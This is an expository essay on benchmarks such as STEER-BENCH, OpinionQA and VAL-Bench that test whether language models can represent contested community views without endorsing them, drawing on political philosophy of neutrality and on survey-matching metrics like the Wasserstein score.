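# Testing whether language models can represent contested views without endorsing them

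## Representing a view without endorsing it

People ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what other people think about subjects such as abortion, God and gun laws. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks (standard tests that give each model a score) to measure how well the models answer. A model scores well on these benchmarks if it states what a community believes in terms its members would accept, whether or not the belief is right.

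*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can answer as different communities would, using 30 pairs of communities with opposed views. One pair is r/Parenting and r/childfree, two forums on the discussion site Reddit. Suppose someone asks both forums, "Will I regret it if I never have children?" Members of r/Parenting might answer that many of them had doubts too, that the first years are exhausting, and that hardly any of them would now choose a life without their kids. Members of r/childfree, who have chosen not to have children, might answer that people can regret either choice, and that regretting a child who exists is much worse than regretting one who doesn't.

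A model that gives the second answer may be representing the view, which means stating what the members of r/childfree believe and why, without asserting that the view is true or good. It may be endorsing the view, which means presenting it as the model's own or as correct. It may also be trying to persuade, which means choosing the arguments most likely to move the person who asked. In any of these cases, the answer may legitimise the view by leading people to see it as more respectable, credible or common than before.

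People often confuse endorsing a view, persuading others of it and legitimising it, but one can happen without another. A debate coach may write a speech to persuade an audience of something the coach rejects. Someone who tells a sister, once, "I think you'd be happier without kids" has endorsed a view but made almost no effort to persuade. Legitimising differs from the other two because it is an effect on an audience, and a speaker can cause it without meaning to. The person who asked about regret may still want three children after reading the r/childfree answer, yet come away thinking that not wanting any is more ordinary than they had thought. Finding out whether that happened requires studying readers as well as the text of the answer.

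### Reports and assertions

The sentence "r/childfree holds that p" is about r/childfree. It can be true when p is false, and false when p is true.

Chen and colleagues found 15 topics that both r/childfree and r/Parenting discuss, including sterilisation. Checking the claim that most doctors refuse to sterilise women under thirty would require clinic records, but checking whether r/childfree believes it only requires reading the forum or questioning its members. A descriptive answer key counts whatever the community believes as the right answer, so a model that replied with accurate clinic statistics would be marked wrong if the members believe something else. This method matters even more for questions of value, such as whether a life without children is a lesser one, because there is no agreed procedure for settling them. Researchers can still check what r/Parenting thinks about such a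 question using ordinary methods, though the work is tedious.

The statement "the community holds p" doesn't specify how many members hold p, how firmly they hold it, or who counts as a member. Chen and colleagues drew on 489,408 comments from the two forums, and their questions have one correct answer per forum. They acknowledge that comparing two communities this way can miss the variation within each. A researcher can therefore check a model's report of a community's view without deciding whether p is true, but still has to decide what it means for so many people to hold a single view.

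People often say things without asserting them. A reporter who quotes a senator is responsible for quoting accurately, not for whether the senator's statement is true. An actor's lines carry no quotation marks, but the audience can see the stage and knows that the actor is playing a part. A lawyer writes a brief to persuade and picks the facts that help the client, and the judge reads it knowing that the same lawyer might have argued the other side for another client.

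A model's answer can resemble quotation, acting or a lawyer's brief. "Members of r/childfree often say that regret runs both ways" is close to quotation. Answering in the first person as a member is acting, and one STEER-BENCH prompt asks for this with the line "You are a representative from a subreddit", followed by the forum's name. A request for the best case against having children produces something like a brief. The acted version seems the easiest to misuse, because only the context shows that nobody is asserting the view, and that context is lost if someone pastes the answer into a real forum.

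Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a constitution for its models in January 2026 that draws a similar line. It separates sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, from performative ones, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's own views. A persuasive essay written at a user's request is performative, so Anthropic doesn't count it as a lie. In another example, a user asks what a tarot card means, and Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes the framework obvious and the user can still ask about tarot's predictive power. Anthropic wants Claude to take more care with alternative medicine, mostly to avoid harm and only secondarily for honesty. That seems right, and it applies well beyond medicine, because an answer that honestly reports a view can still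 cause harm.

### What a model is, and how people steer it

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first set them by training the model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous quantity of text. At this stage, the model will continue almost any text in the same vein, whether it is given the first lines of an angry r/childfree post or an r/Parenting question about toddlers and naps.

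In post-training, developers train the model further on sample answers and on people's judgements about which answers are better, until it replies as a fairly consistent assistant. Its default answer is what it says when nobody has asked for a particular perspective. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this kind of training fits a model to the average of people's preferences and treats their disagreement as noise. They offer early evidence that it also makes the spread of a model's answers less like the spread in a human population. The resulting defaults are also slanted. They cite several studies in which models often leaned male, White, American, liberal and wealthy in perspective, though those models are now old.

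Steering means getting a model to answer from some other given perspective. Chen and colleagues did it in three ways:

- By instruction. A line such as "You are responding from r/Parenting" goes in front of the question, and the model has to rely on whatever it absorbed about that forum in training.
- By examples. The prompt includes a dozen questions on the same topic with answers in the community's manner, and the model follows the pattern.
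- By further training. The researchers continue training the model on a few hundred such questions and answers, which changes its weights.

An instruction or a set of examples affects a model's answers only while it is in the prompt, and the default returns once it is removed. After further training, there is no such text to remove, and the forum's answer may have become the model's default.

Steering often works poorly. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far a prompt can shift a model's behaviour from its baseline. Many models could be shifted only a limited amount, partly because their baseline was already skewed and partly because they moved more easily in one direction than the other. Even a large shift may not be accurate. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model can react strongly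 to the name of a group while exaggerating differences that real members of the group don't show.

### What "not endorsing" can mean for a model

A language model represents a view without endorsing it when its default answers and its developer's stated policy for it differ from that view. Readers can make a similar comparison when a newspaper runs a guest column against the death penalty, checking the paper's editorials and stated policy to find out whether it shares the columnist's position. These tests therefore don't need to settle the hard question of whether a language model believes anything.

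Anyone can check a model's default by asking the question in a fresh conversation with no instruction, preferably several times because answers vary, and can check the developer's policy by reading what it has published. Anthropic wants Claude, by default, to give balanced information on political questions, to avoid unsolicited political opinions, and to provide the best case for most viewpoints when someone asks for it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two rules from an earlier version of the Model Spec, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". These rules are compatible only if presenting a perspective is different from holding it.

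This is a weak sense of "not endorsing". A policy records what a developer intends, which may differ from what the model does, and developers revise their policies. For instance, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update to the Model Spec and describe the Spec as a living document of intended behaviour. Comparing a model's answer with its default also doesn't help when the default already agrees with the community. If a model leans liberal without steering, its answer on behalf of liberals may match its default word for word, leaving an observer with only the policy to distinguish representing from endorsing. Further training on a community's answers can create the same problem by design.

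### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues defined three behaviors a developer might want from a model, one of which is answering for a particular community on request. Other researchers have mostly kept their names for these behaviors. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

Overton pluralism means showing several reasonable views in one answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues write W(x) for the set of all reasonable answers to a question x, and call a response Overton-pluralistic if it covers the whole set. A response about car-free streets might have to include expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping access as it is. Most of the difficulty is in deciding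 which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Somebody still has to judge which answers meet these criteria, and a poorly chosen set can produce false balance, where a fringe claim is given the same weight as a well-supported one.

Steerable pluralism means adopting one view on request. Given the question x and an attribute a, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, the model should produce an answer that follows from a. If someone asks it to put access for people with limited mobility first, its whole answer about the streets should keep to that priority. If the attribute is too broad ("answer as a Christian"), the model is liable to portray the group as more uniform than it is.

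Distributional pluralism means matching the spread of views in a population. Wu and Bodhwani write it as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x for a group g, and the right side is the share of people in that group who give it. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over the three street plans, a model that answers the question many times should split about the same way. Sorensen and colleagues see two drawbacks. Common opinions come out often even when they are harmful, and for a chatbot that serves everyone it isn't clear whose opinions to match.

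Success at one of these does not imply success at the others, as Wu and Bodhwani show with an example. Two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model reverses them, predicting 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. Its overall figure is still 0.5, which matches the population exactly. If the groups were parents and people who have chosen not to have children, the model would be right about the total while swapping the two groups' answers.

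It therefore matters which kind of pluralism a test measures. Tests against opinion surveys mostly measure distributional pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the two best-known ones, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, that way. When researchers first instruct the model to answer as a member of some group, the same questions also measure steerable pluralism. Tests built from what communities write, such as STEER-BENCH, measure steerable pluralism too. So does the Ideological Turing Test, which a model passes by stating an opponent's view so well that people who hold it accept the statement as one of their own. Questions that religious communities write about their own traditions also measure it when they call for the tradition's own answer. In tests with paired requests, researchers ask for matching help on behalf of opposite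 sides and score the difference between the results, which amounts to steering the model twice.

Overton pluralism gets the least attention. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 studies by the kind of pluralism and the people it concerned, counting some more than once. Of the 38 resulting entries, 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it by having 1,208 Americans rate how well models' answers represented their own perspective. The researchers found six distinct viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered two of them, the call for stricter laws (about 61 per cent of participants) and a mixed position (about 5 per cent), would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted by its share of participants, the same answer would score about 0.66.

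Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared the models' coverage of viewpoints with their neutrality, using other people's ratings of political slant. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to be rated as more slanted. This is weak evidence, with a correlation of −0.41 across seven models, but they suggest a plausible explanation: a single bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out minority viewpoints.

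Chen and colleagues say they want to measure how well models reflect communities' views without endorsing or criticising them, and that they avoided judging whether any of those views are correct or desirable. They also warn that models may pick up and amplify the biases in forum posts, and say that nobody should use the benchmark to manipulate public opinion. This leaves open whether anyone can measure representation without judging the view, since somebody still has to choose the communities, write the questions and decide what is reasonable. It also leaves open what harm the measuring or the representing could do, whether to people whose views a model misrepresents or to people who hear from it an accurate account of a view they might otherwise have dismissed.

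## Can a benchmark of contested views be neutral?

In their ethics statement, Chen and colleagues say that STEER-BENCH is meant "not to endorse or critique" the perspectives of the communities in it. For a community such as r/childfree, this could mean three things, and a benchmark can satisfy one without satisfying the others. It could mean that the researchers weren't trying to help or hurt the community's cause, that the answer key doesn't depend on whether the community is right, or that the community will be no better or worse off once companies start training models to score well.

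Political philosophers have names for these promises because they have argued since the 1970s about whether a government can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. They took the idea of neutrality from religious toleration. According to *Neutrality and Utility* (Arneson, 1990), a tolerant state doesn't pursue policies aimed at favouring one sect over another.

### Aim, justification and effect

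In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten gives definitions that apply fairly easily to benchmarks. He uses "conception of the good" to mean a person's idea of what makes a life worth living.

- Neutrality of aim: the state never adopts a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful.
- Neutrality of justification: the state's basic reason for a policy never involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception.
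- Neutrality of effect: the state's policies don't make one conception more or less successful than its rivals, compared with some baseline, unless the state does something to offset the difference.

Philosophers disagree about which kind of neutrality, if any, a state owes its citizens. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), accepted neutrality of aim but rejected neutrality of effect as impracticable. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), defined neutrality by its effects, as helping or hindering the two sides of a contest equally, and argued that states have no general duty to be neutral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside.

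A descriptive answer key can secure neutrality of justification, at least for the marks. Two people might score the same model on r/childfree's questions, one a mother of four who thinks the forum is sad and mistaken, the other someone who was sterilised at 25 and has never regretted it. If both follow the key, they will give the same marks, because whether an answer is right depends only on whether the forum's members hold it.

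The key can't guarantee a neutral aim, because the aim depends on the people using it. A government that wanted to raise the birth rate could use the same questions to train a bot that poses as a member of r/childfree and makes the forum look bad. Chen and colleagues say their aim was neutral, and their method is consistent with that. For instance, they hid the forums' names from the model that wrote the questions, calling them "r/A" and "r/B".

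A benchmark of contested views can't be neutral in its effects. Training a model to do well on STEER-BENCH will probably make it better at representing the forums in the benchmark, but not necessarily people who don't use Reddit. This would be an odd objection to the benchmark in particular, though. Patten points out that almost no policy is neutral in effect, including the basic liberties, which make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive.

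So the ethics statement is correct about the marks, but neutral reasons can still produce a lopsided result. Patten gives the example of legislators who have no opinion about whether the majority's religion is true, but make it the official one because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. Their aim and their justification are both neutral, yet an official church is a clear departure from neutrality. Researchers could do something similar by testing only the largest forums because the data are easy to get.

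Patten's remedy is a fourth kind, neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival conceptions equally. His example is a public field that any group may book for any team sport. If a town has hundreds of softball players and only a handful of people who like cricket, there may never be a cricket match, but the town has treated both groups alike. For a benchmark, equal treatment would mean writing the same number of questions for each community, with the same care. STEER-BENCH does reasonably well on this within a pair, since it uses the same questions for both forums, but it can't give equal treatment to communities it doesn't include.

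### Choices outside the answer key

Whoever builds the benchmark has to choose which communities to compare. Chen and colleagues chose their pairs, including r/atheism and r/Christianity, using expert knowledge and help from a language model. Pairing Christians with atheists will mostly produce questions about whether God exists and whether religion does harm. Pairing them with Muslims would more likely have produced questions about who Jesus was. Neither pairing is wrong, but each makes a different disagreement look like the main one.

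Selecting topics by comment count can also exclude issues. Chen and colleagues kept a topic for their scored questions only if each forum had at least 200 comments on it, which is sensible if the point is to compare two forums. But if members of r/childfree wrote constantly about having to work over Christmas so that colleagues with children could stay home, and members of r/Parenting hardly mentioned it, the test would have no question about an issue that matters a great deal to one community.

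A benchmark of a group's views also depends on who counts as a member. STEER-BENCH uses what people posted in a forum during 2024, which includes visitors who came to argue and excludes comments that moderators removed. Surveys usually let people classify themselves. These choices can reverse an answer. Few American Catholics think contraception is wrong if the term covers everyone who calls themselves Catholic, but all of them do if it covers only those who accept the Church's teaching. A researcher who picks either definition takes a position in an argument that Catholics are still having among themselves.

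A key with one right answer penalises a model for representing dissenters. If 55 per cent of a forum gives one answer to a question and 45 per cent gives another, a model that gives the second answer loses the mark, even though nearly half the members give that answer. Chen and colleagues also discarded questions whose answers came out as "unclear" or something similar. That makes the key cleaner, but it may also remove the questions on which members disagree most, and so make the forum look more united than it is. A key that records the share of members behind each answer would avoid this, but it would be harder to build from forum posts, because people who post a lot would count for more than people who only read.

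Finally, someone decides whether a high score is good. Chen and colleagues call the models' shortfall a "gap" and hope their benchmark will help developers build models that better respect diverse social contexts. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-BENCH*, are more guarded about their own test. It scores whether a model takes a consistent stance when asked to argue each side of a controversy in turn, and they acknowledge that a model can score high while prioritising values many people regard as undesirable.

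Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) take the most cautious approach in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They built OpinionQA, a set of survey questions for comparing models' answers with those of Americans, and call it "a probe rather than a benchmark". They argue that whether a closer match is desirable depends on the application. Perhaps nobody wants a model that can express only a niche set of opinions, but an exact copy of American public opinion may not be desirable either, and a model that adopts any group's views on request could worsen polarisation and create echo chambers. Matching some groups more closely could mean matching racist views, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Santurkar and colleagues therefore want developers to use the questions to understand their models and users to flag failures of representation, but they don't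 want anyone to optimise the score indiscriminately.

This seems like the right attitude, but calling a test a probe doesn't ensure that developers will treat it as one. A benchmark usually comes with a ranking, which shows developers what counts as improvement. But developers can also train against a probe, and once someone does, there is no longer a difference between the two.

Calling a high score good doesn't have to mean that the community is good, either. Patten observes that people often have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, a reason unrelated to the quarrel. Similarly, researchers may want models to represent r/childfree and r/Parenting accurately because they think people deserve to have their views stated fairly. Some people reject that value, but holding it doesn't mean endorsing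 either forum.

### "Unborn child" and "fetus"

Wording is the choice that researchers can least avoid. The name r/childfree, for example, contains an opinion, because "childfree" suggests that its members have escaped something. "Childless" could describe the same people, but it isn't neutral either, and many of them dislike it because it suggests that they lack something.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about thick concepts such as "cruelty", "courage" and "treachery", which describe a thing and evaluate it at once. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate a thing without describing it much. Someone who calls an act treacherous makes the factual claim that a person broke a trust and also condemns the act. Williams didn't think that people could always remove the condemnation and keep a neutral description that applies in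 exactly the same cases. Other philosophers think they can, and the dispute continues.

"Unborn child" works in much the same way, though it may not be a textbook example. At twenty weeks, "unborn child" and "fetus" refer to the same organism. But parents have to look after a child and strangers must not harm one, so a speaker who says "unborn child" assumes those duties before the argument starts. "Fetus" is a medical term that doesn't imply them. It may sound neutral to someone who thinks the duties don't apply yet, but to someone who thinks they do, using it in a moral argument concedes the point in dispute.

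A model asked to represent opponents of abortion can't freely swap "unborn child" for "fetus". "It's wrong to kill an unborn child" includes a reason, that the victim is a child. "It's wrong to kill a fetus" expresses the same judgment without that reason, and many opponents of abortion wouldn't accept it as a statement of their view. The same problem arises if the model has a supporter of abortion rights defend "killing unborn children".

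Williams thought an outsider could understand how a community uses a thick concept, and predict when its members would apply it, without sharing their values. So the answers in a benchmark can use each community's own vocabulary, since the context shows whose words they are. The questions are harder to word because both communities have to answer the same question, and its wording can't be attributed to either. "May a woman end a pregnancy?" avoids both terms, but does so by mentioning the woman's condition and leaving out what she is pregnant with. Researchers could write each question twice, once in each side's vocabulary, and compare the scores to see how much the wording matters, though this wouldn't make the wording neutral.

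VAL-Bench shows that a benchmark can be slanted even when its designers aim for neutrality. Gupta and colleagues had a language model write pairs of questions for opposite sides of a dispute, and they instructed it to phrase them neutrally and avoid loaded language. Their instructions include a worked example about horse meat. Opponents have to explain why people are right to be shocked and which aspects of the practice they find most concerning. Defenders have to explain why the practice is ethical "despite the shock of some people", and what steps they take to look after the animals' welfare. The defenders therefore have to answer a criticism that the opponents are invited to expand. The term "horse meat" may not be neutral either, since the source text mentions that sellers in the Spanish Basque Country prefer "foal meat" because it upsets customers less.

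### Suspending judgement

Scholars in other fields have long described beliefs without judging whether they are true. In the 1960s the sociologist Peter Berger recommended "methodological atheism", which meant studying religion as a human product, whatever the sociologist privately believed. Ninian Smart, a scholar of religion, instead proposed "methodological agnosticism" in *The Science of Religion and the Sociology of Knowledge* (1973). A scholar who takes Smart's approach to the worship of Krishna assumes neither that Krishna exists nor that he doesn't, and tries to describe what Krishna means to his worshippers.

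Anthropologists distinguish between insider and outsider accounts, often called emic and etic, terms coined by the linguist Kenneth Pike. An emic account uses distinctions that members of a community recognise, while an etic account uses the observer's. E. E. Evans-Pritchard used both in his 1937 book on witchcraft among the Azande of central Africa. When a granary collapsed on people sitting under it, the Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports. They used witchcraft to explain why it fell while those particular people were there. Evans-Pritchard set out this reasoning carefully enough that readers can follow it and predict what an Azande would say next. He also wrote that witches, as the Azande conceive them, clearly cannot exist.

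Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways of having people label data, for example by marking which posts are hateful. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask labellers for their own opinions and keep the disagreements. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write guidelines that set out a single view, and labellers apply it whether or not they share it. In an experiment on hate speech, labellers given detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more than those who gave their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues conclude that anyone building a dataset should choose one approach and state which, because the two serve different purposes.

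STEER-BENCH combines these two approaches. Its questions are about what people believe, as in descriptive annotation, but it allows only one correct answer per forum, as a set of guidelines would.

Describing contested views without judging them doesn't imply moral relativism, the view that a moral claim can be true only relative to a group or culture, so that no group is simply mistaken. A report of what r/childfree believes can be true whether or not the belief is. Suspending judgement is a rule for doing a certain job, and a scholar can follow it at work and still argue about religion elsewhere. A descriptive answer key depends on a fact that isn't relative, namely what the members believe, so a model that gets this fact wrong is wrong no matter who is asking.

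The rule can be abused. The philosopher Wayne Proudfoot, in *Religious Experience* (1985), argued that scholars must describe an experience in terms the believer would accept, but may explain it in terms the believer would reject. He accused some defenders of religion of confusing the two, so that the demand for fair description protected religion from criticism. The same could happen with language models. A model should state an anti-vaccine group's view in words its members would accept, but it doesn't need their approval for what it says when somebody asks whether the view is true.

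### Which questions are open?

A descriptive answer key works for any belief. "What did the Ku Klux Klan believe about intermarriage?" has a right answer, and historians and content moderators may need it. But a developer also has to decide when a model may present opposing views without comment, and when it should add that one of them is false or indefensible. Teachers often face this decision, and the philosopher of education Michael Hand proposed a rule for them in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). Under his rule, known as the epistemic criterion, teachers should teach a question as open when people can hold opposing views on it without being contrary to reason.

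A simpler rule is to treat a question as open when enough people disagree about it. Gupta and colleagues used a third rule for VAL-Bench. They looked for disputes in which groups hold substantially different views, the debate is legitimate, and the disagreement comes from different values, priorities, interpretations or interests, "not just factual errors". The three rules give the same result for some questions but not for others.

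| Question | Hand's epistemic criterion | Actual disagreement | Values and not only factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Open | Open | Open |
| Should abortion be legal? | Open | Open | Open |
| Is it right to refuse the measles vaccine for a healthy child? | Closed if the reason is autism; arguably open if it is parental liberty | Open wherever many parents refuse | Open if any part of the dispute is about values |
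| Is one race entitled to rule over others? | Closed | Depends on the place and the year | Open, unless the debate isn't "legitimate" |

A developer has to classify questions one at a time, rather than declare a whole topic such as diet or abortion open. The diet question in the table is easy to classify because it's a moral one, but diet also raises factual questions. STEER-BENCH pairs followers of the ketogenic diet, which is very low in carbohydrates, with vegans, and someone could ask the first group whether their diet cures cancer. That question is open under the disagreement rule, because many people online believe that it does. It's closed under Hand's rule, because the evidence doesn't support a cure, and under the VAL-Bench rule, because the believers are mistaken about a fact. Similarly, whether abortion should be legal is open under every rule, but whether it causes breast cancer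 is a medical question, and large studies have found that it doesn't.

Vaccine refusal is a messier case because it involves both facts and values. Some parents refuse because they wrongly think the measles vaccine causes autism. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed more than 650,000 Danish children and found no link. Others object to the state deciding what goes into their child's body, and correcting their facts wouldn't settle that objection. Many parents hold both views. Under the VAL-Bench rule, the whole dispute probably qualifies because it isn't only a factual error. Under Hand's rule, a model would have to separate the claims, presenting compulsory vaccination as a matter on which reasonable people differ and the autism claim as false. Hand's rule gives the better result here, though it takes more work to apply.

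The rules differ most sharply on racial supremacy. If researchers go by how many people hold each view, the question would have been open in Mississippi in 1950, and it closes only when the number of avowed supremacists falls below some threshold that nobody has justified. The VAL-Bench rule also handles this case badly. Supremacists make many factual errors, but even if someone corrected them all, some people could still think that their own race matters more, which is a difference of values. Only the word "legitimate" could then exclude the question, and Gupta and colleagues don't define it. They had a language model apply the definition, and its selections include segregated schools in the nineteenth-century United States and the fear that a particle accelerator might create a black hole, which looks like a question of physics rather than values.

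Under Hand's rule, the question of racial supremacy is closed because no argument for it survives examination. For Patten, neutrality is grounded in each person's fair opportunity to live by their own idea of the good, so a state has no reason to be neutral towards racial supremacy, which would deny others that opportunity.

Whoever applies Hand's rule must judge which views are contrary to reason, and Chen and colleagues say they avoided this kind of judgement. Some philosophers, for example, think the case against factory farming is so strong that defending cheap meat is contrary to reason. If they applied the rule, the first row of the table might change. Counting how many people hold a view has the advantage that researchers with different convictions can get the same number.

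The two rules can be used for different decisions. Actual disagreement is a decent guide to which views a benchmark should measure, since a model may need to represent any view that many people hold, including false and ugly ones. But something like Hand's criterion is hard to avoid when deciding which views a chatbot should present without correction. A developer who uses it gives up neutrality of justification for that decision and should acknowledge this.

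### The case that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be fully neutral about politics, for several reasons. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. No point on the political spectrum is neutral, because a moderate view is also a view. Silence isn't neutral either, because doing nothing tends to favour whoever is already stronger. No one can confirm that a system is neutral, because the effects are uncertain and the intentions are hidden. People with opinions write the training data and grade the answers, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer in a particular case. Even a plain fact can tilt an answer. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30 per cent,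 the user may take this as support for 30 per cent.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe has a deeper objection, which *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) takes up. Mouffe thinks that conflict between opposed groups is a permanent part of politics, and that a claim to stand above it usually hides the fact that one side has won. She advocates agonistic pluralism, in which opponents compete openly and treat each other as legitimate adversaries. From this point of view, a researcher who lists the "reasonable" views is exercising power, and the neutral language makes that power harder to see.

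Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, and had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. They then compared the models with one another and declined to call any of them neutral or biased. Such a comparison can show that one model describes human rights activists more favourably than another without establishing how favourable a neutral model would be. Buyl and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse rules requiring AI to be neutral, because whoever defines neutrality decides what breaks those rules. Their own choices still shaped the results, and they acknowledge that Western figures are overrepresented in their list.

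These are good arguments, but they are weaker against a benchmark than against a chatbot. If Patten is right that people can be neutral for non-neutral reasons, it is not a problem that neutrality rests on values. The missing midpoint is a serious problem for a model that has to give everybody a single answer about abortion, but a test of whether the model can present each side's view on request doesn't need a midpoint. And although intentions are hidden, anyone can read a published answer key and check whether the marks depend on the merits of a view.

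The strongest objection to a benchmark's neutrality is that researchers leave some communities out. Better marking can't fix this, because a model gets no score for how it represents a missing community's views, and its developer has no number to improve. The communities most likely to be missing are small, poor or offline.

Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality. They quote Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight approaches. A model might refuse to answer, reply with related information, present all reasonable views, or label its own slant. A developer might make a system treat all users alike, match it to each user's politics, or disclose its biases. The eighth approach applies to the whole market, where models with different slants could balance one another. Each approach has a drawback. Refusal, for instance, can keep members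 of a minority from learning their rights.

*The Fluidity of Neutrality* (2004) supports the same reply from political theory. It argues that neutrality is unsustainable at the very abstract level where some liberals defend it, but still valuable, because a government can go wrong by deciding a question it should have left alone. The classic example is which religion is true. A government can stay out of that question without being neutral about everything else.

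Researchers building a benchmark can give opposed communities equal numbers of questions, test both vocabularies, record minority answers, and report a separate score for each community so that a good average can't hide a bad result for one of them. They can also publish the list of communities they considered and left out, with their reasons. Mouffe would presumably say that the list is still a political act, and she'd be right. But the opponents she accepts as legitimate adversaries must share a commitment to liberty and equality, however differently they interpret them, so she also excludes racial supremacists.

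## Tests against opinion surveys

It is hard to tell from forum posts how many members of a group hold each view, but pollsters regularly publish this information. For example, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks thousands of people about gun laws and reports what share of Republicans, Catholics or widows chose each option. Researchers can ask a language model the same question, tell it to answer as a Republican, and compare the distribution of its answers with that of the Republicans surveyed.

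Researchers commonly use three methods to get a spread of answers from a model. They can ask the question many times and count the answers. They can read off the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next thing it will write. Or they can ask it what percentage of a group, such as Republicans, would choose each option. The same model can do well by one method and badly by another.

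### Scoring a spread of answers

Suppose pollsters ask a group how much they worry about crime, and 10 per cent say "not at all", 20 per cent "a little", 30 per cent "a fair amount" and 40 per cent "a great deal". One model, answering for the group, gives 5, 15, 35 and 45 per cent. Another always says "a great deal". Both get the group's most common answer right, so a test with one right answer per group, like STEER-BENCH, would give both full marks.

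The normalised 1-Wasserstein score tells them apart. The 1-Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, is the least total movement that turns one spread into the other, counting how many people have to move and how many steps along the scale each one goes. On an ordered scale with N options, the calculation only needs running totals:

W = |F_G(1) − F_M(1)| + … + |F_G(N−1) − F_M(N−1)|

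score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here F_G(k) is the share of the group that chose option k or a lower one, and F_M(k) is the same share for the model. The distance reaches its maximum, N − 1, when the whole group is at one end of the scale and the model is at the other, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

| Running total | Group | Close model | One-answer model | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not at all" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
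| Up to "a little" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Up to "a fair amount" | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Distance W | | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Score, 1 − W/3 | | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The last column shows why these scores need careful interpretation. A model that uses no information about the group and assigns 25 per cent to each option still scores 0.83, which is higher than the score of a model that gives only the group's most common answer.

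Other measures ignore the order of the options. Total variation distance, for example, is the share of people who would have to change their answer for the two spreads to match, however far they move. It is 0.10 for the close model and 0.60 for the one-answer model. Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because order matters on most survey scales. If everyone in a group said "a great deal", total variation would give the same score to a model that always said "a fair amount" and one that always said "not at all". Ignoring order makes sense when the options have no natural order. For such questions, Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, switches to the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each spread with the average of the two.

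### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Most tests of this kind build on OpinionQA, in which Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls. They read each model's answers from its next-word probabilities and scored how closely these matched the answers of 60 American groups. Representativeness is the average score when the prompt doesn't tell the model whom to answer for. Steerability is the average score for a group when the prompt names that group.

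None of the models represented American public opinion very well. Most agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change, and all 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the most heavily post-trained of its models in the test, typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, which was higher than his rating among Democrats or in the country as a whole.

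To test steering, the researchers picked 500 contentious questions and 22 groups. They identified the group to the model in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a line of autobiography, or as an instruction to pretend. For each question they kept whichever worked best, which favors the models. Most models moved modestly towards the group's views, but they tended to improve by a similar amount for every group, so a model that had represented liberals better than conservatives still did after steering.

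The published scores also show the problem with equal shares. Ada, a small, primitive model, scored highest for every ideological and income group. For very conservative Americans, it scored 0.81, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.66. This is probably because a crude model spreads its answers widely, which raises its score on this measure, and not because ada understood conservatives better. Ada was also the one model that steering didn't help.

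Researchers have since used OpinionQA more widely. Elle tested seven reward models with it, which developers use during post-training to score a chatbot's answers, and found no evidence that prompts could steer them away from their biases. Others use OpinionQA to detect political shifts in models after further training, as in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026).

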